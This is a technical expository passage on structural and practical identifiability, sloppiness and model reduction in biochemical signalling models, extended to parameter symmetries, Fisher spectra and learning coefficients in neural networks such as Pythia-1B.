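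The 2014 comparison applied DAISY and EAR to a larger JAK-STAT model with 23 unknown parameters. Both programs classified the same five as structurally non-identifiable, and DAISY's analysis showed that fixing two of them, both scaling factors, would make the whole model identifiable. DAISY took about two hours and EAR about 30 seconds, but EAR tests only local identifiability, so it would miss an ambiguity like two interchangeable decay rates.

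Structural tests have since become fast enough for routine use. *On structural and practical identifiability: Current status and update of results* (Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2025) updates the review by Wieland and colleagues. It reports a trial of StrucID, a numerical program that calculates how each measurement responds to each parameter and looks for responses that duplicate one another. StrucID took a quarter of a second on a model with 29 parameters, while an algebraic program took more than four hours. Heinrich and colleagues consider the structural problem solved for practical purposes.

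### The profile likelihood

The structural tests use no data, so they can't show whether the measurements at hand are good enough. For that, Raue and colleagues proposed the profile likelihood, which works on one parameter at a time:

1. Fit all seven parameters and record the lowest misfit, measured by the usual weighted sum of squares.
2. Move one parameter, say p₁, a small step up from its best value and hold it there.
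3. Refit the other six and record the lowest misfit they can achieve.
4. Continue upwards until the misfit has risen by more than a chosen threshold or the search reaches a step limit. Then do the same downwards from the best value.
5. Plot the lowest misfit against p₁. The confidence interval is the range over which the curve stays within the threshold.

The threshold for a 95 per cent interval on a single parameter is 3.84. With Gaussian errors and plenty of data, the misfit at the parameter's true value would exceed the minimum misfit by more than this in one experiment in twenty.

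Refitting in step 3 is essential because it lets the other parameters compensate, as they did in the PC12 model. Without refitting, most of that model's parameters would have looked well determined.

The method requires fitting the model many times. Raue and colleagues chose steps that each raised the misfit by about a tenth of the threshold, so reaching the threshold took at least ten refits on each side of the minimum. For the JAK-STAT model, this took about a minute per parameter on an ordinary computer of the time.

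| Parameter | What it sets | Confidence interval | Shape of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Phosphorylation | 1.3 to 3.2 | Closed |
| p₄ | Return from the nucleus | 1.4 to 6.0 | Closed |
| p₃ | Entry into the nucleus | 0.07 upwards, with no upper limit | Open on one side |
| p₂, x₁(0), s₁, s₂ | Pairing, initial amount and two scales | Unlimited | Flat |

A closed profile rises above the threshold on both sides, so the data confine the parameter to a range. If the range is too wide for the purpose, more data of the same kind will narrow it.

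The profile of p₃ has a minimum but levels off below the threshold as p₃ increases, so p₃ is practically non-identifiable. Faster entry into the nucleus leaves fewer pairs and more single molecules in the cytoplasm, but the blot measures only their total, which hardly changes. One remedy is to measure the share of STAT5 that is in pairs. If that is impossible, Raue and colleagues suggest more precise blots at the times when the predicted curves differ most, which is after 50 minutes for phosphorylated STAT5 and after 30 minutes for the total.

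The Fisher information matrix would not have revealed this problem. It gives p₃ an interval from 0.07 to 1.4, because it extrapolates from the curvature at the minimum and doesn't account for the curve flattening out further away.

When no new measurement is possible, the modeller can simplify the model. If a rate can fall to zero without the misfit rising by 3.84, the modeller can't use the data to reject a model that lacks the reaction. If a rate can increase without limit, the reaction is too fast for the data to resolve. For this case, Wieland and colleagues describe how to merge the two forms that the reaction connects or replace a differential equation with an algebraic one.

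A flat profile indicates that a parameter is structurally non-identifiable, so the modeller has to rewrite the model or measure something new. The refitted values of the other parameters show which ones compensate for changes in it. When Raue and colleagues varied x₁(0), the fitted values of p₂, s₁ and s₂ changed in inverse proportion and the rest stayed constant. This reveals, without any algebra, that the products x₁(0)p₂, x₁(0)s₁ and x₁(0)s₂ are unchanged.

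Raue and colleagues added two hypothetical measurements to see what new data would achieve. One was an initial STAT5 concentration of 200 ± 20 nanomolar, and the other was a paired fraction of 0.90 ± 0.05 at 20 minutes. The concentration alone removed the structural ambiguity for all four parameters, because the products were already known. The profile of p₃ closed, but the profile of the pairing rate p₂ remained open even though p₂ was now structurally identifiable.

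The classification depends on the threshold. The table gives joint 68 per cent intervals for all seven parameters, which use a threshold of about 8 for the rise in misfit. A profile that levels off at 5 gives an unbounded interval at that threshold but a finite one at 3.84. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the choice of confidence level arbitrary, but say they know of no other definition that gives a clear criterion and takes account of the actual data.

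### Sloppy models with well-determined parameters

Sloppiness and identifiability are easy to confuse because both involve small eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Sloppiness depends on the ratios between the eigenvalues, whereas practical identifiability depends on how large the smallest ones are relative to the noise. Repeating every measurement 100 times makes all the eigenvalues 100 times larger and shrinks the standard errors of the parameter estimates tenfold, but the model remains equally sloppy because the ratios don't change.

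Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, found that all six sloppy models they examined, including the PC12 model, were at least locally structurally identifiable. For the PC12 model, they assumed that an experimenter could measure all 28 concentrations, far more than the original blots provided. The pessimism of Gutenkunst and colleagues concerned finite, noisy data, so this result doesn't contradict it.

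One of their simulations of practical identifiability used a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. When they measured only the first and last substances in the chain, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. They then searched for experiments that would add the most information to a data set covering half of the substances. These experiments reduced the average error to 4.7 per cent and the largest to 10.5 per cent. But the model was still sloppy by their criterion, which was a ratio of more than 1,000 between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

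Reducing sloppiness can be the wrong aim. In a model of six interacting genes, Chis and colleagues compared experiments chosen to make the eigenvalues as equal as possible with ones chosen to maximize the smallest eigenvalue.

| Aim of the design | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most equal eigenvalues | 50,000 | 22.8% | 80.5% |
| Largest smallest eigenvalue | 1,200,000 | 16.9% | 57.8% |

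The design that left the model 24 times sloppier determined its parameters better.

White and colleagues point out that all four combinations of sloppy and identifiable occur in practice:

| | Identifiable | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | The PC12 model with five designed experiments | The PC12 model with its original data |
| Not sloppy | A straight line fitted to well-spaced readings | A model with a slow process and a very fast one, when the data show only the slow one |

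In the bottom right-hand case, a wide gap separates the parameters that matter from those that don't, so the modeller knows what to leave out. The boundary between identifiable and not identifiable is set at an eigenvalue of about 1, using logarithms of the parameters and measuring predictions in units of the noise. An eigenvalue of 1 then means an uncertainty of about a factor of 2.7.

### Units and coordinates

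The eigenvalues also depend on how the modeller defines the parameters. For the two decaying substances with rates a = 1 and b = 1.2, the eigenvalues were 0.498 for the combination 0.78a + 0.63b and 0.0014 for 0.63a − 0.78b. Suppose the modeller replaces a and b with two new parameters, the first combination unchanged and the second divided by 19. A unit step in the second new parameter is a step of 19 in the original combination, so its eigenvalue increases by a factor of 19², or 361, to about 0.5. The two eigenvalues are now nearly equal, although the predictions and the data have not changed.

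In general, if a matrix A lists how the old parameters change with the new ones, the Fisher matrix becomes

F(new) = Aᵀ F(old) A

White and colleagues note that a suitable choice of parameters can give the eigenvalues any positive values. Gutenkunst and colleagues took logarithms of the parameters, which removes the effect of units. This still involves a choice, because it treats doubling one rate as equivalent to doubling any other.

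In *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016) define sloppiness as a comparison between two ways of measuring the distance between parameter sets. One distance depends on how easily one could distinguish the two sets using noisy data. The other is a reference distance that the modeller chooses, usually the ordinary straight-line distance. A claim that a model is sloppy is therefore incomplete unless the modeller specifies the reference distance.

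Structural identifiability needs no such reference. Dufresne and colleagues group all the parameter sets that produce the same perfect data, and a model is globally identifiable if every group has only one member. A change of coordinates relabels the members without changing the groups. They illustrate this with a person who picks one of two biased coins at random, tosses it four times, and repeats the procedure. The record doesn't determine which coin is which, so most groups have two members. If the coins have the same bias, the record also contains no information about how often the person picks each one, so the group is infinite.

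Profile intervals also keep their meaning when a rate is replaced by its logarithm, because the new limits are simply the logarithms of the old ones. The range of predictions a model can make doesn't change either. White and colleagues treat the possible predictions as a surface and measure its width in each direction in units of the noise. Where the width is much less than 1, a combination of parameters can vary without limit and have no detectable effect on the data. For a sloppy model, the widths typically form a hierarchy like that of the eigenvalues, which suggests that its sloppiness isn't just a result of the chosen units.

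No simple formula converts sloppiness into uncertainty. Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023), in *Sloppiness*, varied the initial amounts in a model of two decaying substances and found no consistent relationship between the errors of the fitted rates and the ratio of the eigenvalues. Changing only the initial amounts could also make the same equations sloppy or not sloppy.

### Predicting with undetermined parameters

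A model with an open or flat profile can still be useful. In *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023) simulated a nine-parameter model of a chain of four proteins, each activating the next, in which the last inhibits an earlier step. They switched the stimulus on and off, recorded the protein levels every hour with errors of about a factor of two, and collected 10,000 parameter sets compatible with the readings.

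With data on the last protein alone, every parameter could vary by a factor of about 100, and only one combination of the nine parameters was well determined. The model could not predict how the other three proteins would behave, but it correctly predicted how the last protein would respond to two very different patterns of stimulation. It also predicted what would happen to that protein if any one parameter became ten times larger or smaller, as a drug or a mutation might cause.

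Measuring each additional protein fixed one more combination of parameters and made that protein's behaviour predictable. Even with data on all four proteins, individual parameters could vary by about a factor of ten, because the data determined only the ratios between activation and deactivation rates.

The pattern of stimulation mattered more than the number of proteins measured. When Grabowski and colleagues kept the stimulus on for one hour instead of four, the model's predictions were imprecise even with data on all four proteins.

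A modeller can test a prediction directly with a variant of the profile that Wieland and colleagues describe. The modeller holds the predicted quantity, rather than a parameter, at a series of values, refits all the parameters under each constraint, and records the misfit. If the resulting interval is narrow, the data determine the prediction even if they determine none of the parameters. The modeller can also use the interval's width to choose what to measure next. Measuring a quantity with a wide interval constrains the parameters further, while one with a narrow interval gives a better test of the model itself.

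The current guidance in *Think before you fit* is to decide early which quantity matters, because an unidentifiable parameter may be harmless for one prediction and critical for another. It recommends checking structural identifiability before collecting data, then checking practical identifiability, and then improving the experiment or simplifying the model. It also recommends testing the fitting procedure on synthetic data by choosing parameter values, simulating the planned experiment with realistic noise, and checking whether the procedure recovers those values. If the procedure will process many data sets, the test should cover values from the whole plausible range.

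Modellers sometimes close an open profile by adding prior information about plausible parameter values. Wieland and colleagues warn that this only masks the non-identifiability unless the information comes from biological knowledge.

Practical identifiability remains much harder to test than structural identifiability. Heinrich and colleagues regard the profile likelihood as the most accurate method, but it is slow for large models, and faster approximations tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Unveiling Scaling Laws of Parameter Identifiability and Uncertainty Quantification*, address the numerical instability of such calculations when the best fit lies in a nearly flat region.

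### When the equations are wrong

All these tests assume that the model's equations are right. A closed profile gives the range of a reaction's rate, assuming that the reaction exists and that the modeller has connected it to the right proteins. If either assumption is false, more data will narrow the interval around a number that corresponds to nothing in the cell. *Think before you fit* leaves such errors outside its scope, but notes that they bias the fitted values and that adding a term for model error often creates new ambiguities. It therefore calls for checking predictions against data not used in the fit.

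Grabowski and colleagues fitted readings from the four-protein chain with two models that had the wrong structure, one with only two proteins and one without the inhibition. Both models made wrong predictions with narrow error bands. Both also visibly misfitted the original readings, but a modeller with more widely spaced readings could have overlooked the misfit in the model without inhibition.

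A model that was too flexible was more successful. It allowed the last protein to inhibit any of three steps, although only one of these connections existed in the simulated cell. With 11 parameters instead of nine, it predicted as well as the true model, and the fitted strengths indicated the correct connection, though with wide uncertainty. However, the correct connection was already one of the three in the model.

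## Reducing the signalling model from 48 parameters to 12

A modeller can try to simplify a model to remove parameters that the data leave undetermined. The PC12 model has dozens of such parameters. Repeatedly deleting the parameter with the least effect and refitting usually fails in a sloppy model.

The two decaying substances show why. Their readings barely determine the difference between the two rates, yet the modeller can't delete either rate. Without one of the substances, the total could never exceed 1, but the first reading is 1.155. With one rate set to zero, the total could never fall below 1, but the other two readings are below 1. The modeller can, however, set the rates equal, which leaves one parameter instead of two and hardly changes the predicted readings.

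In the PC12 model, too, most parameters matter individually, and only combinations of them are poorly constrained. Fixing some parameters at guessed values leaves fewer to fit but doesn't simplify the equations. *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2014) proposed a method that finds simplifications like the equal rates and used it to reduce the PC12 model to 12 parameters.

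### Following the predictions to an edge

The method treats the predictions from each set of parameter values as a point in a space with one axis per measurement. Varying the parameters moves the point across a surface called the model manifold. Two points are far apart if their predictions would be easy to distinguish by measurement.

For the two decaying substances, the surface is a curved sheet in three dimensions, and each edge corresponds to a simpler model. The two rates are equal along one edge, where the sheet folds because exchanging the rates gives the same predictions. Along the other edges, one rate is either zero, so that substance never decays, or infinite, so it is gone before the first reading.

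In a sloppy model the surface resembles a ribbon, long in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest. Moving across a thin direction to the nearest edge hardly changes the predictions, and the model at the edge has one parameter fewer. The manifold boundary approximation method repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Fisher information matrix from the logarithms of the parameters, and find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.
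2. Starting in that direction, follow the straightest possible path along the surface, called a geodesic. Near an edge, the smallest eigenvalue falls towards zero and separates from the others. The direction, which at first mixed many parameters, now involves only a few, typically heading for zero or infinity together.
3. Work out what happens to the equations in that limit, and write down the simpler model.
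4. Fit the simpler model to the predictions of the original one.

The modeller stops when removing another parameter would noticeably change the predictions. The path in step 2 has to curve because the loose combination changes with the parameter values, so the modeller can't locate the edge from the starting direction alone.

### An enzyme reaction

Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, work through a single enzyme reaction. An enzyme E binds a substrate S at rate k₁ to form a complex C. The complex either separates into E and S at rate k₂ or releases the product P at rate k₃. The reduction must preserve the model's predictions of the amount of P at three times.

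At the chosen starting values, the sloppiest direction is

0.84 log k₁ − 0.23 log k₂ + 0.49 log k₃

All three rates take part, and k₂ at first falls while the others rise. Further along the path k₂ turns around, and at the edge k₁ and k₂ both go to infinity. To evaluate this limit, take the equation for the substrate,

d[S]/dt = −k₁[E][S] + k₂[C]

and divide it by k₂. The left side becomes (1/k₂) d[S]/dt, which vanishes as k₂ grows, so

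[C] = [E][S] / K, where K = k₂/k₁

Binding and unbinding are now so fast that they are always in balance, and only the ratio of their rates matters. The free and bound enzyme add up to a fixed total E₀, which gives [C] = E₀[S]/(K + [S]). The product therefore forms at the rate

d[P]/dt = k₃E₀[S] / (K + [S])

This is the Michaelis–Menten equation, with two parameters, K and k₃, instead of three. Michaelis and Menten assumed the balance from their understanding of the chemistry, whereas here it is inferred from the calculation.

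Some limits work only if several parameters change together. When Transtrum and Qiu also let the amounts of enzyme and substrate vary, they found an edge where k₁ and k₃ go to infinity while E₀ goes to zero. Changing only the two rates would turn all the substrate into product instantly, while removing only the enzyme would prevent any product from forming. Together the changes balance, and k₃E₀ stays finite.

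### The 12-parameter model

The PC12 model already leaves out much of the known chemistry. A comprehensive map of the same system has 322 chemical species. Even so, Transtrum and Qiu could remove 36 of the 48 parameters, and the reduced model still fitted the original data and made the same predictions. By Transtrum and colleagues' count, the number of equations fell from 29 to 6. (Other published counts for the original range from 28 to 32, and only 15 are independent.)

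In some limits, a reaction turned off, reached equilibrium, or always ran at its maximum rate. In others, an enzyme never came near its maximum rate, so only the ratio of its two Michaelis–Menten parameters remained in the model. In the subtlest limits, a reaction became very slow and its downstream effect became very strong, so that the two changes balanced.

Each step removed the smallest eigenvalue and left the others nearly unchanged. All the remaining eigenvalues were above about 1, the usual boundary for identifiability. Transtrum and colleagues describe the reduced model as not sloppy.

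The new parameters are explicit combinations of the old ones. In the original model, NGF acts on Erk partly through a chain of proteins: C3G activates Rap1, which activates BRaf, then Mek, then Erk. Eight parameters describe this chain. In the reduced model C3G acts directly on Erk, with a single strength φ built from seven of the original parameters. Grouped by reaction, it is

φ = (BRaf activation / BRaf deactivation) × (Mek activation / Mek deactivation)

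Three of the four terms are ratios of a maximum rate to a Michaelis constant, and the fourth, for the activation of Mek, is a maximum rate alone. The formula predicts that using a drug to halve the activation of BRaf by Rap1 will have the same effect on Erk through this chain as using one to double the deactivation of Mek. This prediction could not be derived from a fitted curve with no link to the chemistry.

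### The result depends on what has to be preserved

The 12 parameters are those needed to reproduce Brown and colleagues' protein measurements. In their 2015 paper, Transtrum and Qiu repeated the reduction for other sets of predictions.

| Predictions to preserve | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| Every protein in the model, under the original experimental conditions | 18 |
| The six proteins with measurements | 12 |
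| Erk's response to EGF and to NGF | 6 |
| Erk's response to EGF | 4 |

Of the six parameters lost between the first two rows, three belong to the PI3K branch, where nobody had measured anything. Two others, including the rate at which NGF leaves its receptor, have almost no effect on the measured proteins. The sixth disappears when Mek and Erk merge into one variable. Without NGF, the two parameters of the C3G branch also disappear.

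If the rough shape of Erk's response to EGF is enough, two parameters will do:

d[Erk]/dt = θ₁[EGF] − P[Erk] and dP/dt = θ₂[Erk]

Here P is the rescaled activity of P90/Rsk, the protein through which Erk switches off its own activation. Erk rises, P builds up in response, and Erk falls again. The parameter θ₁ combines 16 of the original rate parameters with the amounts of five proteins.

Transtrum, Hart and Qiu (2014), in *Information topology identifies emergent model classes*, show that new measurement times or different error sizes usually stretch or bend the surface without changing its edges. Measuring a different quantity can change them. If an instrument records the difference between the two decaying substances as well as the total, the sheet unfolds into a square whose four edges are the limits where either rate is zero or infinite. Equal rates no longer lie on an edge, so the merger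 was a valid simplification only while the measurements could not distinguish the two substances.

### Exact lumping

Some reductions involve no approximation. In exact linear lumping, a modeller replaces the variables of a model with a smaller number of weighted sums that obey equations of their own. Suppose three substrates compete for one enzyme, and each is used up at the rate

aᵢxᵢ / (1 + x₁/K₁ + x₂/K₂ + x₃/K₃)

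If a₂ = a₃, the sum y = x₂/K₂ + x₃/K₃ is used up at the rate a₂y/(1 + x₁/K₁ + y). We can then replace x₂ and x₃ with y without changing the prediction for the first substrate. If all three values of a differ, no such reduction exists.

Jiménez-Pastor, Jacob and Pogudin (2022), in *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems*, wrote a program to find the smallest exact lumping that preserves a chosen output. They applied it to the PC12 model, with the sum of all the concentrations as the output. The reduced model has 7 variables and 4 parameters. Six of the variables describe EGF, NGF and their receptors, free and bound. The seventh is the total amount of everything else, from Ras to Erk, which is constant.

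This model gives the binding of the two hormones exactly but contains no information about Erk's activity. Transtrum and Qiu's model of Erk's response to EGF also has four parameters but describes a different part of the cell. The number of parameters left after a reduction therefore doesn't measure the complexity of the cell's mechanism unless the modeller names the output.

### Whether the reduced model is the mechanism

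Transtrum and Qiu argue that their smallest feedback loop reflects the reality of the collective system and that its components represent real biological components. The formulas connecting the loop to the original parameters support this view. But the loop's structure comes from the original model, and nobody could have inferred it from the output alone.

A brief response to a lasting stimulus can come from negative feedback, in which the output switches itself off, or from a feedforward loop, in which the stimulus activates the output directly and suppresses it through a slower second route. Transtrum and Qiu reduced a 12-parameter, three-component model of each kind to four parameters. The responses to a single step in the stimulus were statistically indistinguishable. The two-parameter versions differ only in whether P builds up in proportion to the output or to the stimulus. They conclude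 that choosing between such mechanisms requires prior knowledge of the system's structure.

A single model can also have more than one reduction. From another starting point, the path for the enzyme reaction leads to an edge where k₂ goes to zero, so that binding is irreversible. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, gives an example in which the choice affects the explanation. A protein A activates a protein B, which inhibits A:

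dA/dt = (1 − A) − k₂AB and dB/dt = k₁A(1 − B)

At one edge, k₁ goes to zero and k₂ goes to infinity while their product stays fixed. B then stays scarce but acts strongly, and the feedback remains. At the opposite edge, k₁ goes to infinity. B is then fully active from the start and inhibits A at a constant strength, so there is no feedback. Someone who saw only the second model would describe a mechanism without feedback.

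Transtrum says that in practice the choice of edge mostly affects the order of the steps and rarely changes the final model. A narrow surface also makes the approximations far more accurate than they are in this small example. Transtrum and Qiu repeated their 2014 reductions from several sets of parameter values that fitted equally well, and reached the same final model each time. This suggests that uncertainty in the starting values is not a serious problem, but it doesn't test whether the original wiring was right.

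Taking two parameters to infinity with a fixed ratio means only that the chosen predictions don't depend on the two values separately. The real values in the cell may be modest, and new conditions can make them matter. For example, a reduced model in which certain enzymes never approach their maximum rates would fail in the experiments that Apgar and colleagues designed, even though it matches the original model on the original data.

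The method also needs a good deal of computation and human judgement, because a computer has to recalculate the Fisher matrix all along each path and a person has to recognize the limit and evaluate it. Where the surface curves sharply, the path can miss the edge, which happened twice while the PC12 model was being reduced. Transtrum and Qiu estimated in 2015 that the method could handle several hundred parameters. Some models have no suitable edges. A straight-line fit, for example, can predict arbitrarily large values, so its surface extends without limit.

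### Deleting parts and combining them

A circuit in a neural network is also a reduced model for a chosen behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. But circuit discovery usually deletes parts of the network, including individual connections in a language model. It rarely replaces several components with a single new one, the way φ replaces a chain of reactions.

Biologists use deletion too. *Identifying Optimal Models to Represent Biochemical Systems* describes a method that removes interactions a model doesn't need under chosen conditions. In one network, a constant rate of production could replace every interaction that started from a certain pair of proteins, which closely resembles ablation with an average value.

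Circuit researchers also tend to skip refitting. After each limit, Transtrum and Qiu adjust the remaining parameters to compensate for what they removed. A circuit normally keeps the network's original weights, because the aim is to explain what those weights do. The deleted parts must therefore be nearly irrelevant without any compensation, a stricter requirement than Transtrum and Qiu's.

Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, explain why low sensitivity is a poor guide to what a modeller can delete. They simplify formulas that a computer has found by fitting data. A formula may respond strongly to a coefficient whose best value is close to zero, in which case the term can go despite its high sensitivity. Another coefficient may have a weak effect but make a small, stable contribution that the fit needs. They therefore also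 measure how far the fitted values are from a particular simplification. To set a parameter θ to zero, the squared distance is

d² = θ² / (variance of the estimate of θ)

The same approach works for setting two parameters equal, with their difference in place of θ. For the two decaying substances, with a measurement error of 0.01, equal rates are about half a standard error from the fitted values, while a rate of zero for either substance is nearly six away. A method that can only set parameters to zero would therefore keep both rates instead of replacing them with one.

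According to Guidetti and colleagues, a recent method for pruning neural networks uses this kind of distance but tests only zero as a target value. Their program also tests infinite values and pairs of equal parameters, and it accepts a change only if the refitted formula still predicts held-out data about as well. They have applied it to formulas but not to neural networks.

Transtrum did work out what the edges look like for an artificial neuron with two inputs and the output

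y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

At an edge, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b grow without limit while their ratios stay fixed. The smooth response becomes a switch that outputs 1 on one side of a straight line in input space and −1 on the other. The three parameters become two, w₂/w₁ and b/w₁, which set the position of the line. The result is a perceptron, one of the earliest kinds of artificial neuron. Applying the method repeatedly to a network would produce a combination of such switches. The derivation uses only the equations, not a trained network, and language models have far too many weights for the method in its present form.

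Combining components could still remove some of the ambiguity in circuits. For example, when either of two attention heads can do a job alone, the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests them. Treating the heads' joint output as a single quantity would remove this dependence. The result would show that the pair does the job, without assigning it to either one.

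## Loose weights and a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

In Transtrum's limit, a single artificial neuron loses one of its three parameters. Whole networks have far more freedom in their weights, and some of it is exact, meaning that the weights can change without affecting the network's behaviour at all. This freedom would undermine circuit claims if it extended to which components perform a function. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They compared how tightly the model's behaviour constrains each component's weights with how much the behaviour changes when that component's output is set to zero.

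### Exact symmetries

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units:

y = a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x)

| Network | w₁, a₁ | w₂, a₂ | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4 | −1, 5 | 24 | 10 |
| Units swapped | −1, 5 | 3, 4 | 24 | 10 |
| One unit rescaled | 6, 2 | −1, 5 | 24 | 10 |

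The three networks agree for every x, not only these two. Swapping the units merely renumbers them. Rescaling works because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the output weight cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for a unit with input weights w, bias b and output weights a. For any positive α, this change leaves the function as it was:

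(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α)

A layer of d hidden units has d! equivalent orderings and d free scales, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering the units leaves the network's output unchanged with any activation function, but rescaling them changes the output with S-shaped ones such as the sigmoid and tanh. Attention also has symmetries, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews.

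The reordered networks are isolated alternatives, like the two decay rates that could be swapped. The rescaled networks form a continuous family, like the rates that mattered only through their product, so the Fisher information matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

These symmetries don't undermine a circuit. A reordered unit computes the same thing under a different index, a rescaled unit has the same effect on the output, and setting either to zero changes the output exactly as before. But the symmetries do affect measures of sensitivity. At x = 1, raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4 in the original network and by 0.2 in the rescaled one. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes more generally that a quantity which changes under such a transformation is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function the network has learned.

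### A theorem about identifiability

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, show that the lack of identifiability is tied to what networks can learn. They compare logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with a network that has one hidden unit:

logistic: f(x) = σ(α + βx)

network: f(x) = γ + δ σ(α + βx)

Here σ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Setting δ to zero disconnects the hidden unit, so α and β can take any values without changing the output. The output is always 1/2 when γ = 1/2 and δ = 0, and also when α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1.

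If the average of Y depends in any way on X, then with unlimited data the best network of a given architecture provably predicts Y with lower squared error than any constant does. This holds for S-shaped activation functions when X has a continuous distribution, and for ReLU when the last hidden layer has at least two units.

The other result concerns smooth models with d parameters. Suppose that some parameter set θ₀ makes the model's output constant, and that four conditions hold:

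1. The Fisher matrix at θ₀ is invertible, so every small change of parameters alters the predictions.
2. Any parameter set whose predictions are close to those of θ₀ is itself close to θ₀.
3. The second derivatives of the predictions stay under control near θ₀.
4. X can take more than d + 1 different values.

Then there is a real relationship between X and Y that the model misses completely, because its best fit is a constant. In logistic regression, this can happen, for example, when the probability is slightly higher at both extremes of x than in the middle. The logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so a flat line fits best. The network can fit slightly better by adding a low step on one side.

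Networks never miss a relationship completely, so a smooth network cannot meet all four conditions. Chatterjee and Sudijono say the first two, which express identifiability, are the ones that fail. But the theorem applies at parameter values where the output is constant, so it doesn't measure how loosely the data determine a trained network's weights. Exact symmetries also don't account for all the freedom in the weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite a result that two networks can compute nearly the same function even if their weights are far apart under every choice of equivalent weights.

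### The spectra of trained networks

Early theoretical work studied very wide networks with random weights. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, found that most eigenvalues of these networks' Fisher matrices are close to zero, while the largest is very large. Most changes to the weights therefore have little effect on such a network, though it is still untrained. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that many experiments on deep networks support the same rough picture.

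Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, consider several systems that perform close to their best, including a trained image classifier. They argue that near an optimum, some combinations of parameters are only weakly constrained and can vary substantially with little effect on performance.

The loose combinations generally mix many components, as in the models of cells, so Bauer and colleagues warn against treating them as parts to discard. For example, the gene network that lays out a fly embryo has some loose combinations of parameters, but knocking out a gene would harm the network's performance even if everything else could readjust.

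Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks by their predictions in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, training method and random starting weights, and saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 models. They represented each model as a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, using the probabilities it assigns to ten classes for each of 50,000 training images.

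The points lie close to a single thin surface. Three dimensions capture 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between models, and fifty capture 98 per cent. Different architectures follow distinguishable paths along the surface, but the training method has little effect on the path. In a smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 84 and 96 per cent.

This comparison uses the images the networks trained on, so it overstates how widely they agree. Fully connected networks had a median error of 1.5 per cent on those images but 39.7 per cent on new ones. For large residual networks, the figures were 0.0 and 9.6 per cent. Networks on the same surface can therefore compute different functions, and the result does not imply that they share a mechanism.

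### Sloppiness that comes from the data

In a model of a cell, the surface of possible predictions is thin because the equations have limited flexibility. Large networks, however, are flexible enough to fit even random labels, so their possible predictions fill the whole space, and only the part they reach during training is thin.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, trace the effect to the data. They examined the correlations among the inputs in collections of images, text and bird sounds. In each collection, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix span a very large range and are spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale. To show what such data do to training, they analysed a linear model, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in the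 direction with eigenvalue λ by

1 − αλ

where α is the step size. Suppose α is 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After 20 steps, about a millionth of the error remains in the first direction, 36 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third. Models that start from different random weights all move quickly along the same few directions and hardly move along the rest, so their paths stay close to a thin surface.

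The surface also becomes thinner when the starting weights are small compared with the true ones, and when training is short. The mathematics covers linear models and some closely related models. For deep networks, the argument relies on the fact that linear classifiers trained on the same images follow a similar surface, although a map built from the linear models alone represents the deep networks less accurately. If the sloppiness does come from the data, it reflects the task more than how the computation is divided among a network's components.

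### The local learning coefficient

The Fisher matrix gives only the curvature at one point, which is incomplete when some eigenvalues are zero. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such cases, measures how much room the weights have. Let K be the difference between the predictions of the trained network and those of a network with nearby weights. The volume of weight settings for which K is less than ε shrinks like

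ε^λ

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ, which here no longer stands for an eigenvalue, is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose two hidden units always respond identically and have output weights 3 and 1. Only their sum, 4, affects the network's output. If the two weights change by u and v, the squared error is proportional to (u + v)². The settings with (u + v)² < ε form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the error were instead u² + v², each weight would matter separately, the acceptable settings would form a disc with area πε, and λ would be 1. Making the tolerance ε 100 times smaller reduces the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by only a factor of 10.

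In simple cases like these, each direction along which K rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and an unused direction adds nothing. A direction along which K rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4, even though its curvature is zero.

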